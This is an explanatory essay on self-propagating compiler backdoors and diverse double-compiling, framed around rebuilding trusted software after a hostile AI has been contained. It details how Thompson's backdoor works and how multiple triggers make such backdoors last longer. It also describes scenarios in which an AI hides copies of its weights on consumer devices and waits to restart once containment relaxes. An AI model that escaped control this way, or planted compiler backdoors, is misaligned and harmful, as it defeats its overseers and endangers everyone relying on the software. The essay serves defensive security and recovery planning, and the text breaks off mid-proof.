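# Self-propagating compiler backdoors, diverse double-compiling, and why recovery toolchains need independent origins

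## Why rebuilding from source does not by itself restore trust

A compiler translates source code, which people write, into an executable, which a computer runs. Since a compiler is itself an executable, an attacker can alter one so that it plants malicious code in the programs it builds. The attacker can also make the compiler plant the same alteration in every later version of itself, so that the alteration can persist without appearing in any source code. Security researchers call this a trusting-trust attack, after "Reflections on Trusting Trust", the 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a working example. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had pointed out the possibility ten years earlier in a security evaluation of the Multics operating system.

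People who erase their computers after a serious compromise and rebuild everything from checked source code still need a compiler to do it. That compiler dates from before the clean-up, so it may put the backdoor into the new software. The problem is worst if the intruder was a capable and hostile AI, which may have reached compilers, operating systems and archives, and may still be running somewhere while people rebuild.

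### From source code to executable

Here is a complete program in the C language:

```c
#include <stdio.h>

int main(void) {
    printf("%d\n", 2 + 2);
    return 0;
}
```

A processor cannot run this text, so a C compiler translates it into a file of machine instructions that prints 4 when run. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) writes c(s, X) for the executable produced by compiling source s with compiler X. This notation leaves out the libraries, the machine and anything else that can affect the output, on the assumption that they stay the same.

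If two good C compilers, X and Y, compile the program, the files c(s, X) and c(s, Y) will almost certainly differ, because the compilers may choose different instructions or produce code for different processors. Both files still print 4 when run. A difference between the outputs of two compilers is therefore not evidence of tampering, which makes tampering hard to detect by comparing them.

Trust in an executable depends on whether it corresponds to its source. Wheeler defines this as always behaving as the source specifies, provided that the underlying machine works correctly. He calls an executable corrupted if it fails this condition, and maliciously corrupted if someone caused the failure on purpose. One run is nearly enough to check a program that adds two and two, but no number of runs can cover every program a compiler might be given.

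A compiler has its own source code, which an earlier compiler must have compiled. If s_A is a compiler's source code, A is its executable and P is the earlier compiler, then A = c(s_A, P), and P is the parent compiler of A. Many compilers are self-hosting, meaning they are written in the language they compile, so a C compiler written in C needs an existing C compiler to build it. The parent is often a slightly older version of the same compiler, but it can be a quite different one. Wheeler mentions the possibility of a loop, in which a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java each build the other.

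A compiler also relies on other programs. GCC, the GNU project's widely used compiler collection, produces assembly language, which a second program, the assembler, turns into machine code. A linker then joins the pieces with libraries of ready-made routines. Together these programs make up a toolchain, and each of them can change what ends up in the finished file.

Building from source always requires at least one executable that already exists, called the seed. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the seed of NixOS, a Linux distribution, as roughly twenty prebuilt programs, including a C compiler, a C library and basic utilities for copying and unpacking files. The NixOS build process uses these to compile the toolchain again in several stages, each using the tools produced by the previous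 one. The final toolchain descends from the seed, although it makes no reference to the seed when it runs.

A deterministic compiler always gives identical output for identical input; without that property, c(s, X) would not refer to a single file. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a simple test, which is to compile the same file twice with the same options and compare the results bit for bit. Most compilers pass, or would pass if they did not write the time of compilation into the output. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats the whole build procedure from the same source gets a bit-identical executable. This requires good records. Wheeler often failed when he tried to regenerate existing compilers by the process that had supposedly produced them, and he notes that many organisations do not record everything needed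 to repeat a build.

### The recovery problem

Suppose a hostile AI has had access to the systems people use to build software, for a period nobody can date exactly. People have stopped it, or believe they have. They have a large stock of source code, which we assume for now is clean, and a collection of old executables, including several compilers. They want operating systems, network equipment and industrial controllers they can rely on. All of that software has to be compiled, so they need a compiler before they can rebuild anything else, and they do not know which of the old ones the AI altered.

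Inspecting the old compilers does little to show whether they contain a backdoor. Wheeler explains that comparing a compiler's executable with its source by hand is impractical because compilers are large and complex and change quickly. A program that did the comparison would have to account for all the rearrangements an optimising compiler makes, and would be about as complex as the compiler itself. No algorithm can decide, in general, whether two different executables behave identically. Testing is little better, since a corrupted compiler can behave correctly on everything except the few inputs its attacker chose.

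Research on losing control of an AI has not yet examined this problem in any depth. The most relevant framework is in Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). In it, people first contain the AI by denying it data centres, networks or power, then neutralise it, and only then relax the containment and recover. Gruetzemacher expects trouble at the neutralising step. An AI could split its weights (the numbers that make up the model) across many consumer devices and leave behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when people are reported to be relaxing containment. He judges that replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had come close to existential.

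He does not discuss compilers or how people would rebuild software, which weakens the claim about replacement. New machines need software, and somebody has to build it with a compiler that already exists. Replacing the hardware removes whatever the AI left on the old machines, but not what it left in the files that people copy to the new ones.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, concludes that even a successful shutdown of the internet would contain a rogue AI without eradicating it, and that people would have to organise the eradication without the internet. Anyone rebuilding software then could not download a fresh compiler or easily check their copy against a colleague's on another continent, so they would depend on what they had stored.

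*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which officials and analysts role-played a US National Security Council meeting about AI agents spreading through the world's digital systems. Participants wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. Both are sensible, but a compromised compiler could insert a backdoor into the backups and into the software used to find compromised systems, even if their source code is clean.

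### Compiling again with the same compiler

Recompiling clean source code works well against ordinary tampering. If an attacker has replaced an executable with a malicious one, anyone with the source and a deterministic compiler can rebuild it and see that the two files differ. Wheeler notes that even if nobody compares them, compiling the next version will often remove the malicious code by accident.

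A trusting-trust attack is designed to survive rebuilding from source. Let A* be a corrupted version of compiler A. It compiles most programs faithfully, but when its input is s_A, the source code of A, it adds the attack to the output. The executable c(s_A, A*), produced by compiling s_A with A*, is therefore corrupted too, even though s_A is clean and anyone may read it. Using the new executable to compile s_A again reproduces the attack, no matter how many times this is repeated. For the same reason, refusing prebuilt executables and accepting only source code does not help if the compiler used to build that source is already corrupted.

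Malka and colleagues showed how widely a compromised build tool can spread an implant in a real operating system. In the NixOS seed, they altered only strip, a utility that removes surplus information from finished executables, without changing any source code or build instructions. They then built a complete graphical installer. Of the 3,791 programs in it that they could start from a command line, 3,790 carried the implant. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip strip.

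The same experiment shows a limit of reproducible builds. If several people build a program independently and get identical files, they have good evidence that this source and toolchain produce this executable, and that nobody swapped the file afterwards. The match doesn't show whether the toolchain itself was tampered with. If everyone starts from the same tampered seed, they will reproduce the same implant, bit for bit, and their agreement may well make them more confident.

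### The compiler bootstrap test

Compiler developers already have a routine check that looks, at first sight, like the answer. It is the compiler bootstrap test, which GCC among others uses. Take the source s of a compiler and any existing compiler b that can handle it, and compile three times:

m0 = c(s, b)

m1 = c(s, m0)

m2 = c(s, m1)

The test passes if m1 and m2 are identical. Both m0 and m1 are compiled from source s, so they should behave alike, even though their bytes may differ because b and m0 generate code differently. Two deterministic programs that behave alike produce the same output from the same input. Compiling s with m0 produces m1, and compiling s with m1 produces m2, so m1 and m2 should match exactly. If they don't, there is a fault somewhere.

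Now suppose b is corrupted and plants the attack whenever it compiles s. Then m0 behaves as s specifies, except for the attack, which it inserts into m1, and m1 inserts it into m2. Because m0 and m1 are corrupted in the same way, they still compile s into the same bytes, so the test passes even though m0, m1 and m2 are all corrupted.

Wheeler takes the theorem from work by Wolfgang Goerigk, who credits the test to a 1986 textbook by Niklaus Wirth. If b, s and m0 are correct, s and m0 are also deterministic, every compilation finishes and the hardware works, then m1 = m2. People read the theorem backwards, but m1 = m2 does not prove that b, s, m0 or the hardware is correct. Even without an attacker, the test exercises only the language features that the compiler's own source uses, so a compiler that mistranslates some other feature will pass.

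The test is still useful for its usual purpose of catching accidental faults. Such a fault in b may well make m0 misbehave, but it will seldom copy itself faithfully into the next generation, so m1 and m2 tend to differ and the developers notice. A trusting-trust attack does copy itself faithfully, so m1 and m2 match and the test misses it.

### Switching compilers, or doing without one

Rebuilders who distrust compiler A might use another compiler, T, instead. In 1984 Draper suggested compiling the suspect compiler's source with a different compiler to remove the malicious code, then compiling once more to obtain a clean version. If T is clean, compiling A's source s_A with it produces an executable, c(s_A, T), that is free of the attack, and so is everything that descends from it.

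But the procedure does not show whether T is clean. As Wheeler points out, schemes of this kind only change which compiler people have to trust completely, and switching from a sound compiler to a corrupted one makes matters worse. Comparing c(s_A, T) directly with A does not help either, because uncorrupted compilers also produce different files from the same source. If people build each new version of A with T, they must protect T perfectly the whole time, since a single lapse could corrupt every later version. After an AI has had unrestricted access to the archives, it is hard to justify trusting any one old compiler completely.

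Avoiding compilers by writing everything in an interpreted language such as Python moves the attack to the interpreter, and quite possibly back to the compiler that built the interpreter. An interpreter carries out a program's instructions directly, without first producing an executable, so people can read the text that the computer follows. But the interpreter is also a program, and even if it runs on another interpreter, the lowest one must exist as machine code. An attacker who controls the interpreter can make it behave maliciously when it runs clean source code. The standard Python interpreter is written in C and built with a C toolchain, and it was among the programs that carried the implant in the NixOS experiment.

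### What would count as evidence

The rebuilders need only grounds for believing that the executable A corresponds to the source s_A. That would not prove the source free of malicious code, but it would let them look for malicious code by reading source, as programmers routinely do, instead of machine instructions. Wheeler defines trusting a tool as having justified confidence that it contains nothing that would affect the result in hand. A trusted tool may be slow and full of defects, as long as the defects do not affect that result.

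Confidence in a rebuilt compiler has to come from something other than the suspect compiler's own output. One option is diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler to check the first rather than replace it. Another is to start from a seed program small enough for people to read in full. Either could fail if the AI had also compromised the second compiler or the machine used for the check.

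## How a compiler backdoor copies itself

### The Multics report

Karger and Schell came to the idea while looking for ways to keep secret access to an operating system. Their 1974 report to the US Air Force, reprinted with a commentary in *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), assessed Multics, a system that many people shared at once. They found several ways to break in, but the maintainers might find and fix any of them. An intruder who wants lasting access therefore leaves a trap door, a hidden change that lets him back in.

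Recompiling a routine removes a trap door written directly into its executable. Karger and Schell had placed a trap door in one Multics routine at MIT when they noticed that the next release would modify and recompile it, so they switched to a different routine.

Altering the compiler would remove the difficulty. Most of the privileged core of Multics was written in the programming language PL/I. An intruder could change the PL/I compiler so that it detected when it was compiling part of the core and added a trap door to the output. Recompiling the core would then put the trap door back instead of removing it. The compiler was also written in PL/I, and the report notes in a single sentence that the trap door could therefore maintain itself even when somebody recompiled the compiler. A footnote adds that an assembler would work just as well.

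Karger and Schell did not build such a compiler, but they thought it quite practical. They estimated that it would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had carried out. Their ordinary trap door had taken about 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time, and they expected a foreign agent to consider even several hundred times their costs nominal.

The report's remedy for tampered executables was to have customers recompile the system from source. The Pentagon's Multics contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to deliver source code for that purpose. A trap door in the compiler defeats this remedy. Some years later, the US government's criteria for its highest class of secure system required developers to compile new versions from source with a strictly controlled compiler. Such control protects the compiler from later tampering but cannot show that it was clean to begin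 with.

### Thompson's three stages

Thompson had read the report, but by the time of his lecture he could cite it only as an "Unknown Air Force Document". He gave the lecture in October 1983, when he received the Turing Award, and published it the following August as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). The lecture builds up the attack in three stages.

The first stage is a program that prints its own source code. Thompson's example is in C, but a shorter one exists in Python:

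```python
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The first half of the line stores text under the name s. The second half prints that text, replacing the blank marked %r with a copy of the text in quotation marks. The doubled percent sign prints as a single one, so the output is exactly the line above.

A self-copying backdoor must insert all of its code into the new compiler, including the code that does the inserting. If it carried a complete copy of itself, that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. The program above avoids this by using one piece of text twice, as the template and as the text that fills it. Thompson points out two other properties of such a program that he needs: another program can easily write it, and it can carry any amount of extra material, which it reproduces along with the rest.

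In the second stage, Thompson shows how information can survive in a compiler's executable after it is removed from the source. C programmers write certain unprintable characters as a backslash and a letter, such as `\n` for a new line. The compiler has to replace this pair with the machine's number for a new line, but its own source code need not contain that number. The source can contain, in effect, the rule "for `\n`, output `\n`", because the compiler that translates it will fill in the right value.

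Now suppose someone wants to add `\v`, for a vertical tab, whose number is 11. The obvious line of source fails, because the existing compiler has no value for `\v`. The programmer must first give the number explicitly, and can then replace it:

```c
if (c == 'v') return 11;     /* compile and install this first */
if (c == 'v') return '\v';   /* then change the source to this */
```

After the change, the source works only because the installed compiler executable already contains the number 11. Every later version gets the number from the compiler that built it, and nobody can find it by reading the source.

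The third stage combines the first two. Thompson altered the C compiler to look for a pattern in the source of login, the Unix program that checks passwords. When the compiler found the pattern, it would produce a login program that accepted either the user's real password or a fixed one known to Thompson. This alteration was plain to see in the compiler's source and would not have stayed secret for long, so he added a second one. It looked for the compiler's source and inserted both alterations into it, using the self-reproducing technique from the first stage. He compiled the altered source once with a normal compiler, installed the result as the official compiler and restored the original source. After that, the executable supplied both alterations at every rebuild, just as it supplied the 11.

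### Three generations of a corrupted compiler

As before, s_A is the clean compiler source and A* is the corrupted compiler, while s_L is the clean source of login. The attacker has installed A* on a machine without its owners' knowledge. The owners rebuild the compiler from s_A three times, first with A* and then each time with the compiler they just built, and then rebuild login from s_L.

| Step | Compilation | Resulting executable | What a reviewer of the source sees |
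|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | altered source, compiled with a clean compiler | A*, corrupted | both alterations, until the attacker deletes them |
| Generation 1 | E1 = c(s_A, A*) | corrupted | clean compiler source |
| Generation 2 | E2 = c(s_A, E1) | corrupted | the same clean source |
| Generation 3 | E3 = c(s_A, E2) | corrupted | the same clean source |
| Login | c(s_L, E3) | accepts the secret password | clean login source |

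A reviewer might catch the backdoor only during the preparation, which may take a few minutes on a machine the reviewer never sees. By the third generation, A* no longer needs to exist. Deleting it, or finding the person who made it, would not affect E3.

### The code Thompson wrote

At a conference in March 2023, Thompson said that nobody had ever asked him for the code. Russ Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, saw the recording and asked Thompson for it. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) includes the program and a line-by-line explanation. The program consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script that prepares the self-reproducing text. The files date from June 1975, eight years before the lecture.

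The backdoor is simpler than the lecture might suggest. It sits in the part of the compiler that reads source code and compares each line with a few fixed pieces of text. One comes from the source code of login. Three others come from the compiler's own source code, and these must appear in the right order before the backdoor copies itself. When the backdoor finds a match, it adds text to the source it has just read, and the rest of the compiler translates the result as usual. Cox had always imagined a more elaborate backdoor that worked on the compiler's internal representation of a program.

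Cox ran the code on an emulator of the Unix of that period. A clean compiler built from the original source occupied 10,724 bytes and the corrupted one 12,918. When the corrupted compiler compiled the original, clean source, the output was also 12,918 bytes. It differed from its parent in six bytes, because each executable contained the name of its source file and the names differed. The next generation was identical to its parent, so the corrupted compiler passed the compiler bootstrap test, which checks for this match. Cox then installed the corrupted compiler, rebuilt the compiler and login from clean source, and logged in as the administrator with the secret password.

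The technique does not depend on anything peculiar to the 1970s. Cox wrote a version for the modern Go compiler, which changes the message printed by a standard first program from "hello, world" to "backdoored!". He removed the alteration from the source, checked with his version-control system that no change remained, and rebuilt the compiler. The new compiler still changed the message. (Wolfgang Goerigk had earlier written a corrupted compiler for Lisp.)

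### What happened at Bell Labs

Thompson let another group at Bell Labs install the program. According to the recollections of people who were there, the attack was detected, contrary to the usual story. Those recollections also give little support to the claim that it subverted the disassembler, a tool that turns machine code back into something people can read. Wheeler writes that nobody ever detected the attack and that it did subvert the disassembler. Schneier (2006), in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, repeats both points, writing that the victims noticed nothing even when they disassembled the program.

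The earliest public account predates the lecture. In November 1982 Dennis Ritchie, who created Unix with Thompson, described the attack on an internet discussion group, and John Mashey, who had been a target of it, replied the same day. *Need trojan horse info* (Plotnick, 1983) includes both messages, recovered from an archive. Mashey had used the systems of the Programmer's Workbench group (PWB), which maintained its own version of Unix. He said PWB found the attack because the compiler's list of functions included a name that appeared nowhere in its source. Thompson had written the extra code as a separate function, and Mashey thought PWB would never have found it otherwise.

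Another symptom was growth in the compiler's size. In *Thompson trojan put into practice*, a thread on a Unix history mailing list, McIlroy (2021) recalled that someone at PWB had noticed an experimental compiler on the research group's machine and taken a copy. Thompson (2021) replied that the compiler grew by one byte when PWB recompiled it, and by another when they recompiled it again. He said they "played with it" until they broke the self-reproducing part. He called the extra byte his own bug, and was not sure that they ever realised what was going on.

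Cox explains that the bug made the program add a zero byte to its stored text at each generation. Since Unix rounded file sizes up to an even number, the executable would have grown by two bytes at every second rebuild. The bootstrap test would have exposed the buggy version, but not the corrected one that Cox ran.

The two symptoms may belong to one investigation. Linderman (2021) recalled in the same thread that a colleague, Larry Wehr, had listed the names in the compiler, possibly because of the extra byte, and found a reference to a function missing from the source. Other details conflict. Ritchie wrote that the attack lasted several months and ended when someone copied a clean executable from another system, whereas Thompson says that PWB broke it by experimenting. Muha (1983), in *Need trojan horse info*, agreed that a comparison of file sizes had revealed the attack, but named Ritchie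 as the culprit and a different Bell Labs site as the victim.

PWB certainly noticed something was wrong, but how much they understood is harder to say. Mashey doubted anyone would have worked out what happened if Thompson had not left his files lying around on the research machine. Thompson said in 2023 that PWB had broken the program without finding out what it was. Wheeler lists Thompson among the people who sent him comments, so the claim that nobody detected the attack may reflect Thompson's own view of it. Mashey wrote his account roughly seven years after the event and from the victims' side, so he is the better witness to what they saw.

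The story about the disassembler has less support. The lecture doesn't mention it, nor do Ritchie and Mashey, and the code that Cox published checks only for login and the compiler. That code does hide itself in one way, because it inserts nothing when a user asks to see the source text after the compiler's first stage, where the insertion would show. Thompson did not keep the version with the bug, so PWB's copy may have contained more, but it did not stop an ordinary utility from listing the telltale name.

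According to Mashey, PWB had to accept the new compiler's executable from the research group along with its source, because C was changing so quickly that an old compiler could seldom compile the source of the newest one. PWB could not have avoided the attack by building the new source with its own old compiler, which would probably have rejected it.

### Triggers, payloads and fragility

Wheeler divides any version of the attack into triggers and payloads. A trigger is a condition under which something malicious happens during compilation. A payload is the code that carries it out, including whatever the compiler inserts into its output. A useful attack needs at least one trigger that produces something of value to the attacker, such as the altered login program, and another that passes the attack on to the next compiler. It also has to go undiscovered, at least for a while. An attack that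 people find after several years may already have given the attacker access to many other systems, and by then it may be hard to tell who was responsible.

The attack can fail when software changes in ways the attacker cannot control, a risk Wheeler calls fragility. A trigger may fire on a program the attacker did not intend to target and cause strange behaviour that somebody investigates. It may also fail to fire because the text it matches has changed. If the login trigger stops firing, the attacker loses one backdoor, but if every trigger that recognises the compiler stops firing, the next rebuild from clean source produces a clean compiler, which ends the attack.

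Muuss (1983) made this argument in *Need trojan horse info*, before Thompson gave his lecture. He took the story for a clever ruse. He thought the work excessive for a joke, and pointed out that many sites made their own changes to login, which would probably break whatever method the compiler used to recognise it. The story was true, but the weakness he described was real. Thompson's code finds login by exactly matching one line of 21 characters, so an extra space in that line would have disabled the backdoor.

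The payload has a similar weakness. The code that Thompson's program adds to login uses several of login's own variables, some of which don't appear in the trigger line. If someone had renamed one of those, the trigger would still have fired, but the compiler would probably have reported an error in code that nobody at the site had written. Such an error may reveal the attack as well as stop it.

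Attackers can make the attack less fragile by using many narrowly defined triggers. A narrow trigger seldom fires by mistake. For example, Thompson's code uses one line from the compiler that is too common to identify anything, but it acts on that line only if it has already found a more distinctive one. Small changes break narrow triggers, but if a new release breaks one of the triggers that recognise the compiler, another can still fire and insert the whole attack.

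A backdoor with several triggers is more likely to survive changes to the compiler. Suppose, for illustration, that each release has a 10 per cent chance of breaking any given trigger, independently of the others, and that one working trigger is enough to copy the whole backdoor. A single trigger then has a 12 per cent chance of lasting through twenty releases, since 0.9^20 is about 0.12. With three triggers, the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − (1 − 0.9^20)^3, or 32 per cent, and with ten it is 73 per cent. The real chances with several triggers would probably be lower, because rewriting one part of the compiler may break more than one at once. Copying the backdoor doesn't repair a broken trigger, since the copy looks for the same outdated text.

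Such an attack therefore tends to stop working over time unless the attacker maintains it. Wheeler argues that the attacker may be able to do so, because a corrupted compiler puts backdoors into the systems that people build with it, quite possibly including the machines used to develop the next compiler. The attacker can return through one of these backdoors and install new triggers. An AI that was still running could do the same, or it might start with triggers that depend less on exact wording.

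More triggers also mean more code and more chances for someone to notice it. Wheeler expects attackers to limit the number of triggers and to focus on compilers that are widely used or that build especially valuable software. Even if a corrupted compiler malfunctions, the backdoor may go undetected, because programmers are used to compiler defects and may work around the problem in their own code without asking what caused it.

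The trigger can be outside the compiler itself. Since GCC passes its output to an assembler as text, an altered assembler could search that text for a pattern. Wheeler also mentions loaders (which put programs into memory to run), libraries, privileged programs and the core of the operating system. The implant in the NixOS experiment spread from a utility that only tidies up finished executables. People who check only the compiler may therefore miss an attack in one of the programs around it.

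### Why testing and source review miss the attack

Source review can catch the attack only in the brief period when the altered source exists. Neither better source analysis tools nor reviewing only the changes between versions removes this limit.

Testing has almost no chance of finding a backdoor with a narrow trigger, even though the backdoor changes what the compiler does. The usual method is to compile many programs and check that they behave correctly. A variant generates the programs at random and compares the results with those of a second compiler, which is a good way to find accidental mistakes. But there are about 3 × 10^41 possible strings of 21 printable characters, and Thompson's trigger for login matches only one of them.

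Testers are likely to compile login, since it is part of the system, and almost certain to compile the compiler, which developers commonly use as one of its own tests. The triggers fire in both cases, but the tests still pass. The altered login program accepts correct passwords and rejects wrong ones, so a tester would have to type the secret password to see anything unusual. The new compiler translates ordinary programs correctly, as its parent did. Muuss ended his message by challenging readers to design tests proving that the compiler's first stage did not contain the sabotage, which ordinary testing cannot do.

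Security software that watches for suspicious activity also has trouble detecting a corrupted compiler, because a corrupted compiler, like any other, reads source code and writes new executables. Tools that look for backdoors in executables usually search for known patterns, and Wheeler notes that an attacker can run the same tools in advance and revise the malicious code until it goes undetected.

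The remaining option is to examine the compiler's executable, which is how PWB came across the attack. They succeeded because Thompson had made two mistakes that a more careful attacker would correct: his stored text grew at each rebuild, and his function kept its name. The extra 2,194 bytes, about a fifth of the clean compiler's size, would remain, but they would look suspicious only to someone who knew how large the file should be. Cox knew because he had built a clean compiler from the same source. People rebuilding after a compromise also have the source, but they may not have a compiler they can trust to build it.

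## How diverse double-compiling detects the attack

### Spencer's suggestion

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) rebuilds a suspect compiler through a second, unrelated compiler and checks whether the result is bit-for-bit identical to the suspect. The programmer Henry Spencer proposed it in November 1998, in a few sentences sent to a mailing list on open-source software. He got the idea from a 1970 book's exercise for finding compiler defects. He did not pursue it and, as Wheeler reports, eventually forgot it.

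*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), first presented at a conference in December 2005, named the method and gave the first detailed description of it. Like Spencer's message, it covered only compilers that compile their own source. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation extended the method to compilers built by a different parent compiler and added formal proofs.

Several other people had come close. Draper's 1984 proposal also involved compiling twice, starting with a different compiler. In 2000 Lawrence Lee described most of the procedure but implied that the final file might differ from the original. Wolfgang Goerigk and two colleagues remarked in 1997 that an equal result from an independent implementation ("whatever that is") might perhaps increase confidence, but they did not explain what independence would mean or what people would be more confident about.

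None of the earlier proposals for rebuilding with a second compiler noted that the rebuilt file could be identical to the original. A computer can quickly check whether two files are identical, but not whether two different files behave alike. Because DDC compares files, an outsider can also examine a compiler that is already in use and publish the result for everyone who has the same file, whereas Draper's scheme requires each user to recompile the compiler before using it.

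### The procedure

The compiler under test is an executable, A, that supposedly came from source code s_A. Its parent, P, supposedly came from source code s_P. The tester also needs a trusted compiler, T, that can compile s_P. Trust has the limited meaning given earlier: there are good grounds for believing that nothing in T will affect this particular result. (The dissertation writes c_A, c_P and c_T for A, P and T.) The tester compiles twice:

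stage1 = c(s_P, T)

stage2 = c(s_A, stage1)

The tester then compares stage2 with A. If they are identical, A corresponds to s_A, provided that certain assumptions hold.

Supposedly, a grandparent compiler, G, compiled s_P to produce P, and P then compiled s_A to produce A. The tester repeats these two steps with T in place of G. The test uses P's source code but not P itself, so it still works if P has been lost.

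Many compilers are self-parented, meaning s_P and s_A are the same. Developers often build a new release with an old compiler, then have the release compile its own source again so that the compiler benefits from its latest improvements. In that case stage1 = c(s_A, T), and anyone looking for malicious code has to read only one body of source. In the general case, P may be an older version of A, or differ from it only in its settings or in a library it contains. Reviewers then have to read both s_P and s_A.

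Wheeler strongly recommends a regeneration check before the test. The tester repeats the process that supposedly produced A, using the original compiler, and checks that the result is identical to A. For a self-parented compiler, this means checking that c(s_A, A) = A. This check is the control for DDC. If it fails, the tester has the wrong source, settings or libraries, or the compiler is not deterministic, and DDC could not have produced a match. Passing does not show that A is clean, because a compiler with a self-copying backdoor also passes.

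The tester can treat an assembler or library as part of the compiler if it runs during compilation, and a library as part of the source if the compiler only copies it into its output. The machines, the program that compares the files and the method of obtaining the files must also be free of anything that would affect the result.

### Why a different compiler leads to the same file

Several readers of Schneier's post rejected the method because two good compilers produce different files from the same source. They argued that if the compilers choose different registers or instructions, the final files cannot match bit for bit.

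However, DDC compares what stage1 and P each produce when they compile s_A, not T's output with P's. Stage1 and P are different files and can run at different speeds, because T and G generated them in different ways. But both were compiled from s_P, so both behave as s_P specifies. Since s_P is the source code of a compiler, it determines which registers and instructions that compiler selects when it translates s_A. Stage1 and P therefore select the same ones and produce the same file.

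T can even generate code for a different kind of processor. Stage1 and P then cannot run on the same machine, but they still produce the same file when they compile s_A for A's processor. Wheeler considers this an improvement on using two compilers for the same processor.

The compiler bootstrap test relies on the same reasoning. For a self-parented compiler, DDC performs the first two compilations of that test, with T as the starting compiler. The bootstrap test then compares the result with the output of a third compilation, which descends from the same starting compiler, whereas DDC compares it with A, which has a different origin. A compiler that passes the bootstrap test already meets many of the conditions for DDC.

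### A toy example

Suppose a compiler's source code, s_A, contains the statement `double n` and specifies that the compiler should translate such statements as `ADD n,n`, which adds n to itself. The trusted compiler, T, translates them as `SHL n,1`, which doubles n by shifting its binary digits one place to the left. The compiler defined by s_A is self-parented. A is a clean copy of it, and A* is a corrupted copy with additional instructions, `EXTRA`, which insert themselves into the output whenever the input is s_A. The table shows the relevant part of each file.

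| File | Testing the clean compiler A | Testing the corrupted compiler A* |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler under test | `ADD n,n` | `ADD n,n` and `EXTRA` |
| Regeneration check: s_A compiled with the compiler under test | `ADD n,n` | `ADD n,n` and `EXTRA` |
| stage1: s_A compiled with T | `SHL n,1` | `SHL n,1` |
| stage2: s_A compiled with stage1 | `ADD n,n` | `ADD n,n` |
| Is stage2 identical to the compiler under test? | yes | no |

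Both compilers pass the regeneration check, but only the clean one passes DDC. The two DDC stages produce the same files in both columns because the compiler under test never runs during them. It is used only as a file for comparison, so its triggers cannot fire.

A narrow trigger hides the backdoor from ordinary testing but not from DDC, which can detect the backdoor without triggering it. `EXTRA` must be in the file to do any harm, so the comparison will reveal it.

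The test misses the attack if T contains the same attack. T adds `EXTRA` when it compiles s_A, so stage1 contains `SHL n,1` and `EXTRA`. Stage1 also adds `EXTRA`, so stage2 is identical to A*. If T instead inserts different malicious code, stage2 contains that code and matches neither A nor A*.

Schneier describes a slightly different version of the test. He compiles s_A once with A and once with T, uses each result to compile s_A again, and compares the two final files. This is equivalent to DDC for a compiler that regenerates itself. But if A* puts a backdoor into login and does not copy itself, compiling s_A with A* gives a clean compiler, and the two final files match even though A* is corrupted. DDC would reveal the difference because it compares stage2 directly with A*, so it catches ordinary tampering as well as the self-copying kind.

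### The three proofs

Wheeler proved three theorems about DDC in first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements about objects and their relations. A program called prover9 found the proofs, and a second program, ivy, checked each step. His formulas also keep track of the programming languages, the machines and even the way each machine stores text. Without those details, two relations are enough to begin with:

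- accurate(X, s) means that compiler X translates source s correctly.
- corresponds(E, s) means that executable E does exactly what s specifies, and nothing else.

The first theorem says that if stage2 equals A, then A corresponds to its source. It has five premises, in which the arrow means "implies":

```
1. accurate(T, s_P)
2. accurate(X, s_P) → accurate(c(s_P, X), s_A)     for any compiler X
3. accurate(X, s) → corresponds(c(s, X), s)        for any X and s
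4. stage1 = c(s_P, T)
5. stage2 = c(s_A, stage1)

Conclusion: stage2 = A → corresponds(A, s_A)
```

T translates s_P accurately (premise 1), so stage1 translates s_A accurately (premises 2 and 4). Stage2 therefore corresponds to s_A (premises 3 and 5). If A is identical to stage2, A also corresponds to s_A.

Premises 4 and 5 describe what the tester did, and premise 3 is close to a definition of correspondence, so the result depends mainly on premises 1 and 2. Premise 1 requires only that T translate s_P correctly, so T may contain backdoors aimed at other programs. T has to handle any unusual language features that s_P uses, but the tester can add a step that rewrites those parts, even by hand, and count that step as part of T. Premise 2 requires s_P to describe a compiler that would translate s_A faithfully.

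This theorem assumes nothing about how A was made and does not require any of the compilers to be deterministic. The proof first establishes, without reference to A, that stage2 corresponds to s_A. Because A matches stage2, A also corresponds to s_A.

The first theorem would be of little use if clean compilers seldom produced a match. The second shows that under normal conditions they always do. It keeps premises 1, 3, 4 and 5 and adds five more:

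```
6.  A = c(s_A, P)
7.  corresponds(P, s_P)
8.  deterministic(s_P, s_A)
9.  deterministic(s, i) and corresponds(E, s) and corresponds(F, s)
       → run(E, i) = run(F, i)
10. c(s, X) = the executable contained in run(X, s)

Conclusion: stage2 = A
```

Here run(E, i) is everything program E outputs when given input i. Premise 10 defines compiling as running a compiler and keeping only the executable it produces, not the warnings or other messages. Under premises 6 and 7, A and P are what they are supposed to be.

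Premise 8 says that any program correctly built from s_P gives the same output every time it receives s_A, on any of the machines involved. A program can have this property for some inputs and lack it for others. Wheeler's example is a C program that reads a number and adds one. It must print 6 when given 5, whichever compiler built it, but its output for 2,147,483,648 may differ because the C standard guarantees a much smaller range for an ordinary integer. DDC requires this property only for s_A. T and G need not be deterministic, since premise 8 concerns only the compiler that s_P describes.

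The second proof follows the informal explanation above. Stage1 corresponds to s_P because T translated s_P accurately, and P corresponds to s_P by premise 7. Stage1 and P must therefore produce the same output when they compile s_A, so stage2 equals A. The proof does not need premise 2. If s_P describes a faulty compiler, stage1 and P have the same faults, and stage2 still matches A.

The third theorem supports premise 7. If G compiled s_P to produce P, and G translated s_P accurately, then P corresponds to s_P. This follows directly from premise 3:

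```
11. P = c(s_P, G)
12. accurate(G, s_P)

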